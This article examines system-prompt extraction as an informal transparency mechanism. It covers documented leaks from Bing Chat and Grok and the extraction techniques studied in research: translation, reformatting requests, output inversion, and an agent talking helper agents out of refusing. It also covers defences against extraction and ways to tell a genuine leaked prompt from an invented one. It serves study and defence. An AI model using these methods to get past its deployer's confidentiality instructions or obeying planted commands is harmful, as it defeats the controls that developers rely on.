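# System-prompt extraction by users as an informal transparency mechanism

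## What system prompts are and why users try to read them

A system prompt is text that a developer or deployer places before a conversation to tell a chatbot's underlying language model how to behave. It may give the chatbot a name and a tone, rule out certain topics, or explain how to search the web. Most companies keep this text confidential and instruct their models not to reveal it, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of what system prompts contain and what users think of them.

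Since 2022, users have tried to read chatbots' hidden system prompts, usually by extraction, which means getting a model to print its own instructions through ordinary use. The results have at times embarrassed companies. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Extraction has become an informal way to check what companies tell their chatbots to do.

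### What the model receives

Each time a user sends a message, the application assembles one long text and passes it to the model, which writes a continuation. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out the behaviour OpenAI trains its models to show, describes this input as a list of messages, each labelled by source: "system" for OpenAI itself, "developer" for whoever builds an application on the model, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies, and "tool" for the output of a program such as a search engine.

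Take an invented case. A furniture shop has built a help chatbot on another company's model, and a customer who has already asked about delivery now wants to return a sofa. The model receives the following, in this order:

| Part of the input | What it contains here | Who supplies it | Does the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Today's date and a rule against giving out other people's personal data | The model's developer | No |
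| Developer message | Be friendly, recommend the shop's own delivery service, do not discuss rival shops, keep these instructions private | The shop | No |
| Tool descriptions | How to look up an order and how to search the help pages | The shop | No |
| Earlier turns | The question about delivery and the chatbot's answer | The customer and the model | Yes |
| New question | Whether a three-week-old sofa can go back | The customer | Yes |
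| Retrieved text | A help page that allows returns for 28 days | The shop's search tool | Usually not |

The text in the last row is added only after the model has called the search tool. The application puts the result in the conversation and runs the model again. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, so earlier turns can be lost without the user knowing.

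In everyday usage, "the system prompt" covers the first three rows together. In commercial products, system prompts can be as long as a short book. In *Claude's System Prompt*, the blogger dbreunig (2025) counted 16,739 words in the May 2025 prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, compared with 2,218 for OpenAI's o4-mini model in ChatGPT. By July 2026, the prompt for Claude Fable 5 had reached about 25,000 words, or 70 pages, according to AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026). Instructions for using tools account for much of the growth.

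The term "hidden instructions" is broader and covers everything the model is told that the user is not shown, including notes the application adds during a conversation or attaches to retrieved pages. Security specialists have moved towards this broader view. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, added "system prompt leakage" to its list for language models in 2025 and renamed it "hidden context exposure" in 2026, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. "Hidden" means only that the product does not display the text to the user. Eric (2026) points out in *Hidden Context Exposure* that the model can draw on anything in its input when it writes a reply, however the developer has labelled it.

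### Which instruction wins

These sources can conflict, so developers train models to rank them. The ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, and OpenAI calls its own version the chain of command. Its highest-ranking rules, called "root" rules, come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. System messages rank next, followed by developer messages, user messages, and then guidelines, which are default habits that even an implied wish can override. For example, a user who asks for realistic pirate talk lifts the default against swearing. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies have no authority. If two messages of equal rank conflict, the later one prevails.

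In the furniture shop, then, the model should politely refuse when a customer asks how the sofa compares with a rival's, because the shop's message outranks the customer's. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example involving the lowest rank. A user asks whether a basketball team won, the model searches the web, and one of the results contains a planted command to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. The model should report the score and ignore the command.

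Because of the ranking, an instruction the user has never seen can override a request the user has just made, which is why the hidden text deserves attention from anyone judging a leak. The model learns this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to it and partly because no training covers every situation. A user's message therefore sometimes prevails over a developer's order to keep the prompt secret.

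### What the text leaves out

Training shapes a chatbot's general habits before it receives any prompt, so much of its behaviour is not written in the system prompt. AI World describes the prompt as only the last step after training. A rule learnt in training is stored in the model's numerical weights and applies even when the prompt is empty. Neumann and colleagues blur the distinction between training and prompting when they write of "core system prompts" that developers embed during training.

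The product also has layers outside the model. OpenAI lists monitoring, policy enforcement and memory among the parts that its Model Spec does not describe. A separate filter may block a question before the model reads it, or an answer before the user sees it. The service may also route a question to a different model, which can respond differently to the same instructions. A refusal can come from the prompt, training, a filter or a substitute model, and a leaked prompt that doesn't mention the refused topic rules out only the prompt.

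A developer can change a system prompt faster than it can retrain a model. The application supplies the prompt with each conversation, so an edit can take effect within minutes. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures, explains that retraining often takes weeks or months. The company first writes down the values it wants. People and AI systems then turn that document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers and train the model on them.

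xAI's edits to the prompt for its "Ask Grok" function in July 2025, which Neumann and colleagues trace, show the difference in pace. On 9 July the company deleted a line encouraging well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. On 12 July it added a similar permission back. On 15 July it removed a passage on dry humour and vulgarity, and told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A copy of the prompt taken on 10 July would have been out of date two days later.

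AI Futures argue that this speed makes the prompt the easiest place for a hasty attempt to bias a chatbot. They add that a patient company could instead train the bias in, where it would be subtler and disclosing the prompt would not reveal it. Steering, meaning a developer's deliberate choice to push answers in a particular direction, is therefore easier to catch through leaked prompts when it is impulsive than when it is carefully prepared.

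### Four routes to the instructions

The public learns about hidden instructions in four ways. One is extraction, in which the model produces the text, so readers depend on it having copied accurately. Two others don't involve the model. Someone finds the instructions in downloadable software or a web page's code, or an insider passes them on. The fourth is official publication by the developer. Anthropic does this for Claude, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that its archive goes back to July 2024.

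Inference from behaviour gives users only a suspicion that some instruction exists, not its text. One episode in May 2025 involved this route and two of the other three, and each gave evidence of a different quality. Grok began answering unrelated questions with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa, and users could see that something had changed before they had any document. xAI published its prompt only after the outcry. The wording of the offending instruction that circulated at the time came from Grok's own account, which AI Futures warn the model could have made up.

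### From Twitter bots to public archives

Extraction is nearly as old as public chatbots built on large language models. In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a typed message could make GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, ignore its developer's instructions and follow new ones. Willison named the weakness prompt injection. On 15 September Twitter users used it on a bot that the job site remoteli.io had set up to reply to tweets about remote work. They made the bot post nonsense and threats, and also got it to reveal its instructions. The Decoder preserved these instructions, which told the bot to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work in the 'we' form". The blogger Shawn Wang used the same weakness to expose the prompts of Notion AI, a writing assistant, according to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*.

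Extraction became widely known through Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that Microsoft presented on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print the rules at the top of its input, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The rules gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and forbade it to disclose that name. They also forbade jokes that could hurt a group of people and replies that would violate the copyright in books or song lyrics. On 9 February another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different approach, which was good evidence that Bing Chat had not invented it. By 10 February Liu's original request had stopped working, but he soon found another that worked.

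On 14 February, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine and formed "part of an evolving list of controls". One of the rules, which Willison (2023) quoted at the time, stated that they were "confidential and permanent". Neumann and colleagues cite later Microsoft workshop material that recommends this phrase to developers as a reason their own chatbots can give for declining to reveal a prompt.

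Early finds like these were scattered across social media and blogs. Two collections on GitHub, a site for sharing code, now hold many of the later ones. The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator keeps one of them, *CL4R1T4S*, which Ecosyste.ms' *CL4R1T4S* entry dates to 4 March 2025. Pliny (2025) invites anyone to send in prompts that they have leaked, extracted or reverse-engineered. Contributors must name the model and version, but they need to give the date only if they know it and notes on the context are optional, which is little documentation for a text that its developer may rewrite the same week.

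The other collection, system_prompts_leaks, belongs to Ásgeir Thor Johnson (asgeirtj on GitHub), who extracted the long Claude prompt of May 2025. By autumn 2026 it covered chatbots and coding tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and others. Beam's profile of the project, *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*, lists 25 contributors and about 68,000 stars, which are bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. Beam's profile of CL4R1T4S, *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S*, lists one contributor and about 26,000 stars.

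Those contributor counts show how informal the mechanism is. Tens of thousands of people follow the archives, and a few dozen at most maintain them. Nobody has a duty to extract a given prompt, so a product that interests no volunteer may go unexamined, and readers can't infer from a missing entry whether the product's instructions are harmless. Companies have no duty to respond to a leak either, and Microsoft confirmed Liu's text by choice.

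Researchers rely on the same volunteers. Neumann and colleagues drew partly on community collections to classify what prompts contain. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine* compares about 250 files from twelve companies, all taken from Johnson's archive. AI World, which also worked from a GitHub collection, cautions that extraction is getting harder and that the texts need careful handling.

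### Who extracts prompts, and why

The people in this history include students, a data scientist, a blogger and a pseudonymous activist, and their motives overlap. The oldest motive is curiosity, which Hackaday's *All System Prompts For Anthropic's Claude, Revealed* calls healthy, though it notes that companies have rarely welcomed it. Status is another motive. On LeakHub, a site connected with CL4R1T4S, volunteers earn points for contributions and climb a leaderboard. A prompt counts as verified there once two different users confirm it.

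Others treat a successful extraction as a security fault to repair. The OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023), an entry in a register of AI incidents, presents Liu's discovery as the exploitation of a vulnerability and does not mention openness. A third archive carries a *Security Notice* advising AI start-ups to keep passwords and business logic out of their prompts and to update the text periodically so that extracted copies become outdated.

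Some users try to read system prompts because they suspect that the prompts steer the chatbot's answers. Pliny argues that hidden prompts determine what a chatbot may not say, which roles it must play and which political assumptions it starts from, so a user who has not read them cannot take its answers as neutral. Suspicious users are the most likely to look for steering and to see it in an innocent line.

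Other users read system prompts to copy them. A prompt from a successful product is a worked example of how to instruct a model, refined through user feedback. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for system_prompts_leaks lists learning professional techniques from such prompts as the archive's first purpose, ahead of transparency. A developer who wants to borrow well-made tool instructions may not care how the company steers its chatbot.

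## How hidden instructions come out, and why they are hard to keep secret

A system prompt is hard to keep secret because it has no effect unless the model reads it, and the model can repeat whatever it reads. A shop can keep other information, such as its supplier contracts, from its chatbot's users by never giving it to the chatbot.

An instruction to keep the prompt secret is just another instruction in the same text as the user's question. It competes with the user's request and with the model's training to be helpful, and a small change in the user's wording can determine whether the model reveals the prompt.

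Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, traced this competition inside models. Before a model writes each piece of a reply, it scores every earlier piece of text for relevance and converts the scores into weights, called attention. In successful extractions, attention shifted from the secrecy instruction to the user's request as the reply began. The request scored higher, and because weights grow exponentially with scores, a two-point lead gives it about seven times the weight. The team then added a trained signal after the secrecy instruction to draw attention back to it. This protected prompts about as well as the best existing defences, which supports the explanation.

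Secrecy instructions also fail in commercial products. Yang and colleagues sent extraction requests to 1,200 live applications on six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They judged that 81% to 93.5% of the applications leaked their prompts, depending on the platform. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions not to reveal their prompts. When no developer would confirm an extracted prompt, the researchers accepted it if the model gave consistent answers at least seven times in ten and two reviewers agreed. These percentages are therefore less certain than results from tests with known prompts.

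### What each route yields

Sometimes the model prints its instructions when a user asks. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its instructions and received 6,973 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Claude Code's helper agents refused at first, but Claude Code persuaded them when the researchers told it to try. This method can give the full, exact wording, but the model may also skip or condense passages, and nothing in the output shows where it did.

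A model that refuses a plain request for its system prompt may still reveal it in another form, such as a translation. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, got Bing Chat's rules in Japanese when the same request in English failed, probably because a filter was blocking word-for-word copies. Translating the result back into English gives a paraphrase, so its exact words are not reliable evidence of the original wording.

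In a later version of their paper, the researchers report extracting the prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages in March 2024 and comparing the results with a version that was already public. The extractions agreed with each other, but they lacked three sentences of the public version and contained an extra one. The missing sentences are the ones a reader looking for steering would most want to see, since they covered widely held views that Claude might disagree with, stereotyping, and controversial topics. The researchers thought that Anthropic had probably edited the prompt in the meantime, but the extractions alone don't show whether the company removed the sentences or the model left them out.

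Asking a model to restate its prompt as structured data, like that in a program's settings file, works in a similar way. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, attribute this to refusal training, which teaches models to recognise requests for disclosure, while a request to reformat text looks like routine office work. The model may return the full prompt, a fragment or a loose summary.

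Some products display the model's reasoning before its answer, and that reasoning may mention an instruction. The user then sees only a fragment of the prompt, usually the rule the model is applying to the question. There is little direct evidence on this route. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, had a model produce its reasoning, a record of its tool use and a final answer, and then passed on only the answer. Extraction became less accurate, so the withheld parts had contained information about the prompt. But the experiment tested deliberate extraction, so it does not show how often reasoning reveals an instruction by accident.

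Instructions found in downloadable software or a web page's code are in the developer's own wording. Zheng and colleagues took the instructions for one of Claude Code's helper agents and compared the text in the downloadable package with the text extracted from the model. The two scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, but their wording differed. But the package does not contain anything that the company's servers add later, and it may include passages that the program uses only in certain circumstances or no longer uses.

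The last route is to infer the prompt from a chatbot's ordinary answers, without getting the model to disclose anything. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a separate model to do this. It needed 64 short answers to harmless questions, such as what the chatbot could be used for. On 29 real prompts from the GPT Store, its guesses averaged about 90 out of 100 for similarity of meaning but only 6 on a measure of shared word sequences. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats such reconstruction as a different kind of attack from taking the prompt itself.

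A reconstruction is therefore a paraphrase, and its length is not a reliable guide to the length of the original. Prompts averaging 433 tokens were reconstructed in about 204, because the system had learnt from prompts of roughly that shorter length. A reconstruction also misses any instruction that the sampled answers did not trigger. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that plays a historian until the user types a certain keyword, when it becomes a futurist. Without the keyword, the reconstruction describes only the historian. An instruction about a single politician would also stay hidden unless somebody asked about that politician.

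### Tests with known prompts

Researchers can measure extraction properly when they know the true prompt and can compare it with the output. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito did this in an early large-scale study of 853 mostly short prompts and 11 models of the time. They made up to 105 requests per prompt, which cost less than a dollar on GPT-4. They counted an extraction as approximate if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, and as exact if it contained every sentence word for word. From GPT-4, they recovered 86% of prompts approximately and 63% exactly. None of the prompts included an instruction to keep it secret.

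Three of the 2026 papers ran tests that were closer to current products. Li and colleagues used longer prompts and agents that operate a screen. Sahu and colleagues kept only prompts that the models had refused to reveal when asked directly. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, ran two automated attack programs against small open models, first without defences and then with various defences in place.

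| Test | Models | Known prompts | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito | 11, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 853 | At least 90% of tokens, in order | 68–95% of prompts, depending on the model |
| Li and colleagues, chatbots | GPT-4o | 150, from about 100 to over 4,000 tokens | No pass mark; scores out of 100 | Best method: 75 for meaning, 31 for key terms |
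| Li and colleagues, agents | Six agents for phone, web and PC, running on GPT-4o | The agents' own prompts | The same scores | Best method: 78–87 for meaning, 4–77 for key terms |
| Sahu and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | Disclosure of any part, even in paraphrase | 50–96% of prompts, using one structured format |
| Nayan and colleagues, no defence | GPT-2, Falcon3, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 | Drawn from a public collection of role descriptions | Identical text | 73–95% of prompts |

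The percentages are not comparable because "success" can mean anything from an identical copy to a fragment. Even a copy that meets the 90% rule could omit an important instruction. A tenth of the 16,739-word Claude prompt from May 2025 is about 1,700 words, and an instruction to ignore certain sources fits in one line.

The scores for meaning also overstate the attacker's success. A direct request recovered none of the key terms (the names, operations and constraints that make a prompt specific) from any of the six agents. It still scored between 53 and 63 for meaning, presumably because all texts about operating a screen resemble each other, so the best method's 78 to 87 is less impressive than it looks. That method's recovery of key terms ranged from 77% for one phone agent to 4% for a web agent with very wordy tool descriptions.

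Measures of shared wording can score a wrong extraction above a correct one. Li and colleagues took an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings, and compared it with two supposed extractions. One repeated the sentence but turned each action into something the agent must refuse to do, and it scored 84 out of 100 on a standard overlap measure. The other gave the right meaning in different words and scored 27. Anyone judging a leaked instruction should check the negations before trusting a high similarity score.

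Longer, more structured prompts were harder to extract. When Li and colleagues moved from short role descriptions to production prompts of over 4,000 tokens, a standard attack became less accurate on every measure. Some of these prompts came from the same volunteer archives that publish leaks, including Johnson's. Any inaccuracies in those leaks wouldn't affect the test, because the researchers installed the prompts themselves and knew exactly what GPT-4o had received.

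### Defences and what they cost

The cheapest defence is an instruction to refuse. Zheng and colleagues tested it with known prompts on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. A simple order not to reveal the prompt lowered the similarity between the extracted and true texts by only 6%. Describing the common types of attack in the prompt lowered it by 18.4%. (Their larger study of 41 commercial models had no true prompts to compare with.)

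Li and colleagues found that a refusal instruction did little to hide what a prompt was about but much more to protect its details. With the instruction in place, their best method's score for meaning fell from 81 to 73, while its recovery of key terms fell from 50% to 15%. None of their attacks had been designed to get past a defence, and a determined user would adapt.

The wording of an instruction to refuse can greatly affect how often a prompt leaks. Sahu and colleagues had another model rewrite each prompt so that it forbade partial disclosure, covered requests to convert the text, and put secrecy above any formatting request. For one structured format, leaks from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 61% of prompts to 4%, but leaks from GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 96% to 63%, and those from LLaMA-3-8B from 89% to 54%. The researchers did not measure whether the rewritten prompts made the chatbots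 less useful. Their example of a rewritten prompt also forbids the model to acknowledge that the secret exists, so a chatbot's denial that it has a certain instruction is poor evidence that it doesn't have it.

Developers can instead check the reply before the user sees it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito built a filter that returned a blank reply whenever five consecutive words matched the prompt. Their original attack then failed every time on the three models they tried, including GPT-4. But the filter only catches text that matches the prompt's wording. When they asked for the text in a disguised form that they could convert back, they still recovered between 68% and 80% of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model. They recovered almost nothing from the smallest model they tried, Alpaca-7B, because it was too weak to follow the request. More capable models are more useful to developers, but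 the same capability makes them better at disguising text to get it past a filter.

The furniture shop example shows why paraphrases are hard to stop. The shop's prompt forbids its chatbot to discuss rival shops. If a customer asks about a rival and the chatbot replies that it can only help with the shop's own furniture, the reply reveals the rule without copying any of the prompt. A filter that compared meanings could catch that reply, but it would then be blocking the polite refusal that the shop wanted. The exact-copy filter can also block a correct answer about the shop's opening hours if the prompt contains them and the answer repeats five words of it.

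Nayan and colleagues measured how much of a prompt's meaning still gets past a filter. On Qwen 2.5, under one of two attack programs, the filter cut the share of prompts copied exactly from 95% to 19%, but the average similarity of meaning fell only from 0.99 to 0.63. On LLaMA 3.2, under the other program, exact copies fell from 92% to 3% and similarity from 0.99 to 0.48. This is a real improvement for a company guarding a password, but a paraphrase may be enough for a user who wants to know whether a chatbot has instructions about a politician.

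A more radical defence is to encode the prompt by replacing its sentences with strings of numbers that affect the model similarly. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, one such method kept identical copies to 4% or less and similarity of meaning to 0.30 or less. Yang and colleagues compared seven defences and found that extra instructions preserved an application's usefulness but protected its prompt poorly, while output checks and encoded prompts gave better protection but made the application less useful. Their own method, which keeps the readable prompt and adds only the trained signal, scored over 33% higher on usefulness than two leading encoded designs and gave similar protection.

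Some defences give attackers false text. Yang and colleagues tested seven defences, including planted fake prompts. PromptKeeper, one of the systems that Nayan and colleagues compared, checks each reply for signs of a leak. If it finds any, it has the model answer again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. PromptKeeper almost eliminated identical copies of the prompt. It also means that a user can extract text word for word from a chatbot's actual input and still not have the instructions that govern its normal answers.

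Detectors try to recognise an extraction attempt before the model replies. *The Model's Tell* (2026) presents one called LeakGauge, and notes that some rival methods need a second model as large as the one they protect, which is expensive when that model is big. Nayan and colleagues' detector, AdvGuard, looks for series of related questions within a session. It kept the rate of identical copies of the hidden instructions to 1% or less and added an average of 33 milliseconds per question. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless questions, against up to 12.5% for an existing detector, PromptGuard. Once AdvGuard flags a series, it blocks the rest of the session, so a false alarm can deny an innocent user more than one answer.

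AdvGuard is designed for one persistent attacker working in one session, and its developers do not claim that it handles cooperation between accounts. The volunteers who supply the public archives work from many accounts and can pool their findings. A detector also cannot protect instructions that a company ships inside its own software.

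## How to tell a genuine prompt from an invented one

Some defences deliberately feed users false text, but a model asked for its system prompt can also make up a plausible one without anyone intending it. An invented prompt can read exactly like a real one, so the style of a leak doesn't show whether it is genuine.

### Why models invent prompts

A language model writes a reply by predicting what is likely to follow its input. When a user asks for the system prompt, text that looks like a system prompt is a likely reply whether or not the input contains one. The model can copy a prompt that is in its input, but it can also invent some or all of one from patterns it learned in training.

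Models learn what system prompts look like from the many that companies and leakers have published. Zhang and colleagues noted that models can write prompts about as well as people can, and concluded that anyone extracting a prompt needs a way to tell the real text from an invented one.

Developers also train models to describe themselves, and a small amount of this training can have a large effect. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples taught it who had made it, but these were enough that it sometimes credited Ai2 with other developers' models too.

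A model can name its maker and recite its maker's values without a system prompt. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 what model it was through the programming interface (API), where Anthropic's published prompts do not apply. Claude replied that Anthropic had created it and that it was built to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". A reader who found that phrase in a leak could easily take it for a line of the system prompt.

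Models sometimes name the wrong developer. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that did this in its tests mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A wrong company name at the top of a leaked prompt is a reason for doubt, but the right name is weak evidence that the text is genuine.

A single leak can also mix real and invented text. Richard Weiss, who extracted the prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on the day of its release, was used to Claude models making up sections near the beginning. Readers therefore need to judge the line that interests them separately, because it can be inaccurate even if the rest of the leak is accurate.

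### Other ways a leak can mislead

In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then xAI's $300-a-month model, would not reveal its prompt and sometimes stopped after printing a few parts. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, later added two innocent explanations for what had looked like deliberate secrecy. The prompt contained formatting tags that the web page may have failed to display, which would have cut the text short. Or the model may have searched the web and repeated the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. Willison could not tell which was right because Grok 4 Heavy did not show how it had arrived at its answers. Anyone repeating an extraction should turn web search off if the product allows it, because otherwise the model may find and repeat the earlier leak.

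Leaks can also combine versions or go out of date. A volunteer who assembles a long prompt from several sessions may join passages that the company never used together. This is harder to notice in a longer text. Pliny published a supposed prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 within hours of the model's release on 1 September 2026, and Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* put the file at 2,195 lines. Confirming a few of those lines would not verify the others.

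Two users can extract different prompts that are both genuine. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it does not publish. Companies may also vary prompts by country, subscription or experiment.

The user may have supplied the instruction. Many chatbots let people save standing preferences, which the application adds to the model's input. A user can also type an instruction early in a conversation and crop it out of the screenshot. In both cases, the model repeats text that was in its input but did not come from the developer.

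A forger can invent a prompt without using a model. In June 2024 an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian bot whose ChatGPT credits had run out, and the post went viral. According to the Daily Dot, the message included a "prompt" field with an order to argue for the Trump administration on Twitter. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reported that the message could not have come from its models and that the activity probably originated in the United States. However, someone had used OpenAI's models to write some of the account's earlier posts.

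Developers can plant false text too. TechBriefly (2025) reported that when a supposed GPT-5 prompt circulated in August 2025, users of the forum Hacker News suggested it might be a decoy or "canary" prompt. A canary is a distinctive passage that a developer plants to help it recognise a leak. Planted text could come out identically in every extraction.

### Checks, from weakest to strongest

**A consistency check repeats the extraction in fresh sessions and compares the results.** Models choose their words partly at random, so an invented text should change between attempts, while a copied text should stay the same. Zhang and colleagues automated the check by training a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, based on other extractions of the same prompt. Its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time on most models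 and 80% of the time on the weakest, Alpaca-7B.

Consistent extractions tended to be good copies in that test, but every model in it had a prompt. The test therefore did not measure how often a model without a prompt will invent the same text repeatedly.

Research on other kinds of error suggests that a model could invent the same prompt repeatedly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer each time. As models grow larger, errors that vary between attempts become much rarer, but repeated errors stay as common or become more common. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, similarly found that techniques for detecting false output actually detect inconsistency.

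Getting the same text repeatedly doesn't show whether it came from the system prompt or from training. Weiss's extraction from Claude Opus 4.5 included a section labelled "soul overview", part of a text of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only change was a missing parenthesis. But the text was not in the system prompt. Anthropic had used it to train the model, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, and the model had memorised it.

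Having other people extract the same prompt, from other accounts and places, rules out explanations that involve one user, such as saved preferences, a planted instruction or an edited screenshot. LeakHub uses this kind of check when it requires two users to confirm a prompt. The attempts are still not fully independent, because everyone is questioning the same model.

Even different models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong, and more accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Invented paragraphs should match less often than that, because multiple-choice questions leave little room to differ. But two sessions with one model have more in common than two models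 from different companies, which should make matches more likely.

Agreement between extracted texts is more informative when they were obtained by different methods. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT, Willison tried several approaches, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably real. OpenAI had already announced that study mode ran on custom system instructions, so he at least knew that a prompt existed.

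**Details that the model could not guess suggest that a prompt is genuine.** The current date is one such detail, because the model cannot learn it from training. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, 15 August 2025. He had supplied no system prompt, so OpenAI must have been adding text.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, then extracted a longer text that contained the date and an oddly named setting, "desired oververbosity", with a value of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison could not reproduce the whole text, but he judged the leak probably accurate. He found the same term in earlier ChatGPT leaks, and when he asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting without mentioning a number, the reply was about 3 out of 10.

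These clues differ in strength. The date proves that hidden text exists but doesn't show that the other lines are genuine. The odd term would have been better evidence if nobody had published it before, since a model may learn from earlier leaks. A model could also guess 3 by chance. For the same reasons, an instruction that mentions last week's product launch is more convincing than one that asks the chatbot to be honest.

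**Readers can compare the text with the product's software or an archived web page.** This check doesn't rely on the model having copied its prompt accurately. Zheng and colleagues, whose extraction from Claude Code closely matched its software, also tested two coding tools whose prompts are in public source code. Their best extraction from Google's Gemini CLI scored 0.92 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, but their best from OpenAI's Codex CLI scored only 0.67. Readers should still look for the disputed line in the code, because an extraction can score high overall and still omit or reverse an instruction. An archived page also gives a date.

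One test is to compare the extracted prompt with an official text, such as the prompts Anthropic publishes. Willison noted that Pliny's copy of the Claude 4 prompt opened with the material Anthropic had published, then continued with tool instructions that the company had not published. The match shows that the extraction worked well on the part anyone can check, which makes the rest more credible but doesn't prove it.

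A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a leaked line can be genuine and still be missing from the official archive. In July 2025 xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok partly on an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that instruction in the history of xAI's published prompts.

**The developer can confirm whether a prompt is genuine** because it knows what the model received. According to eWeek, xAI's Igor Babuschkin confirmed the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump. By contrast, Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* acknowledged that the "verbatim" prompt Grok gave in May 2025 may have been invented.

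Readers should check exactly what a company has confirmed, because it may confirm where a text came from without confirming every sentence. Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that Weiss's text came from a real training document and that most extractions were "pretty faithful", though not always completely accurate. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic released the full document, which had over 35,000 tokens, in January 2026. Differences between the released document and Weiss's text could be the model's errors or later revisions, since Askell had said that Anthropic was still working on the document.

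### How much a match is worth

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A leaked prompt contains a line telling a chatbot to avoid criticising its maker. Before any checks, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the line is real. If it is real, the chance that a new session will print it word for word is 80% rather than 100%, because models sometimes skip or reword lines. If the first session invented it, the chance is 10%.

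Of 1,000 such leaks, 300 would contain a real line and 700 an invented one. The table shows how many would pass each check.

| Result | Real lines | Invented lines | Chance that a matching line is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| Two independent matches | 192 | 7 | 96% |
| Two matches, when an invented line that has matched once recurs 60% of the time | 192 | 42 | 82% |

The second and third rows both describe two word-for-word matches and differ only in what they assume about invented lines. The second row assumes that the model invents lines independently in each session. In the third, a first match suggests that the model tends to repeat this invention, so a second match is less surprising. Under that assumption, a third match would raise the figure only from 82% to 86%.

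A different kind of check can provide stronger evidence than repeating the extraction. Suppose that half of all real lines also appear in the product's downloadable software, but only one in 1,000 invented lines does. Finding the line there would raise the reader's estimate that it is real from the original 30% to over 99%, even without repeated extractions.

If the new session did not print the line, the chance that the line was real would fall from 30% to 9%. This assumes that both sessions received the same prompt, which is doubtful when a company runs several versions.

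### JustAsk and its 41 models

The largest recent extraction study relies mainly on agreement between attempts. Zheng and colleagues built JustAsk, an AI agent that tries different ways of questioning a model and favours those that have worked, but still tries neglected ones. In January 2026 they used it on 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Twelve were closed, 23 had downloadable weights and six were community-modified versions. JustAsk made up to 20 attempts on each.

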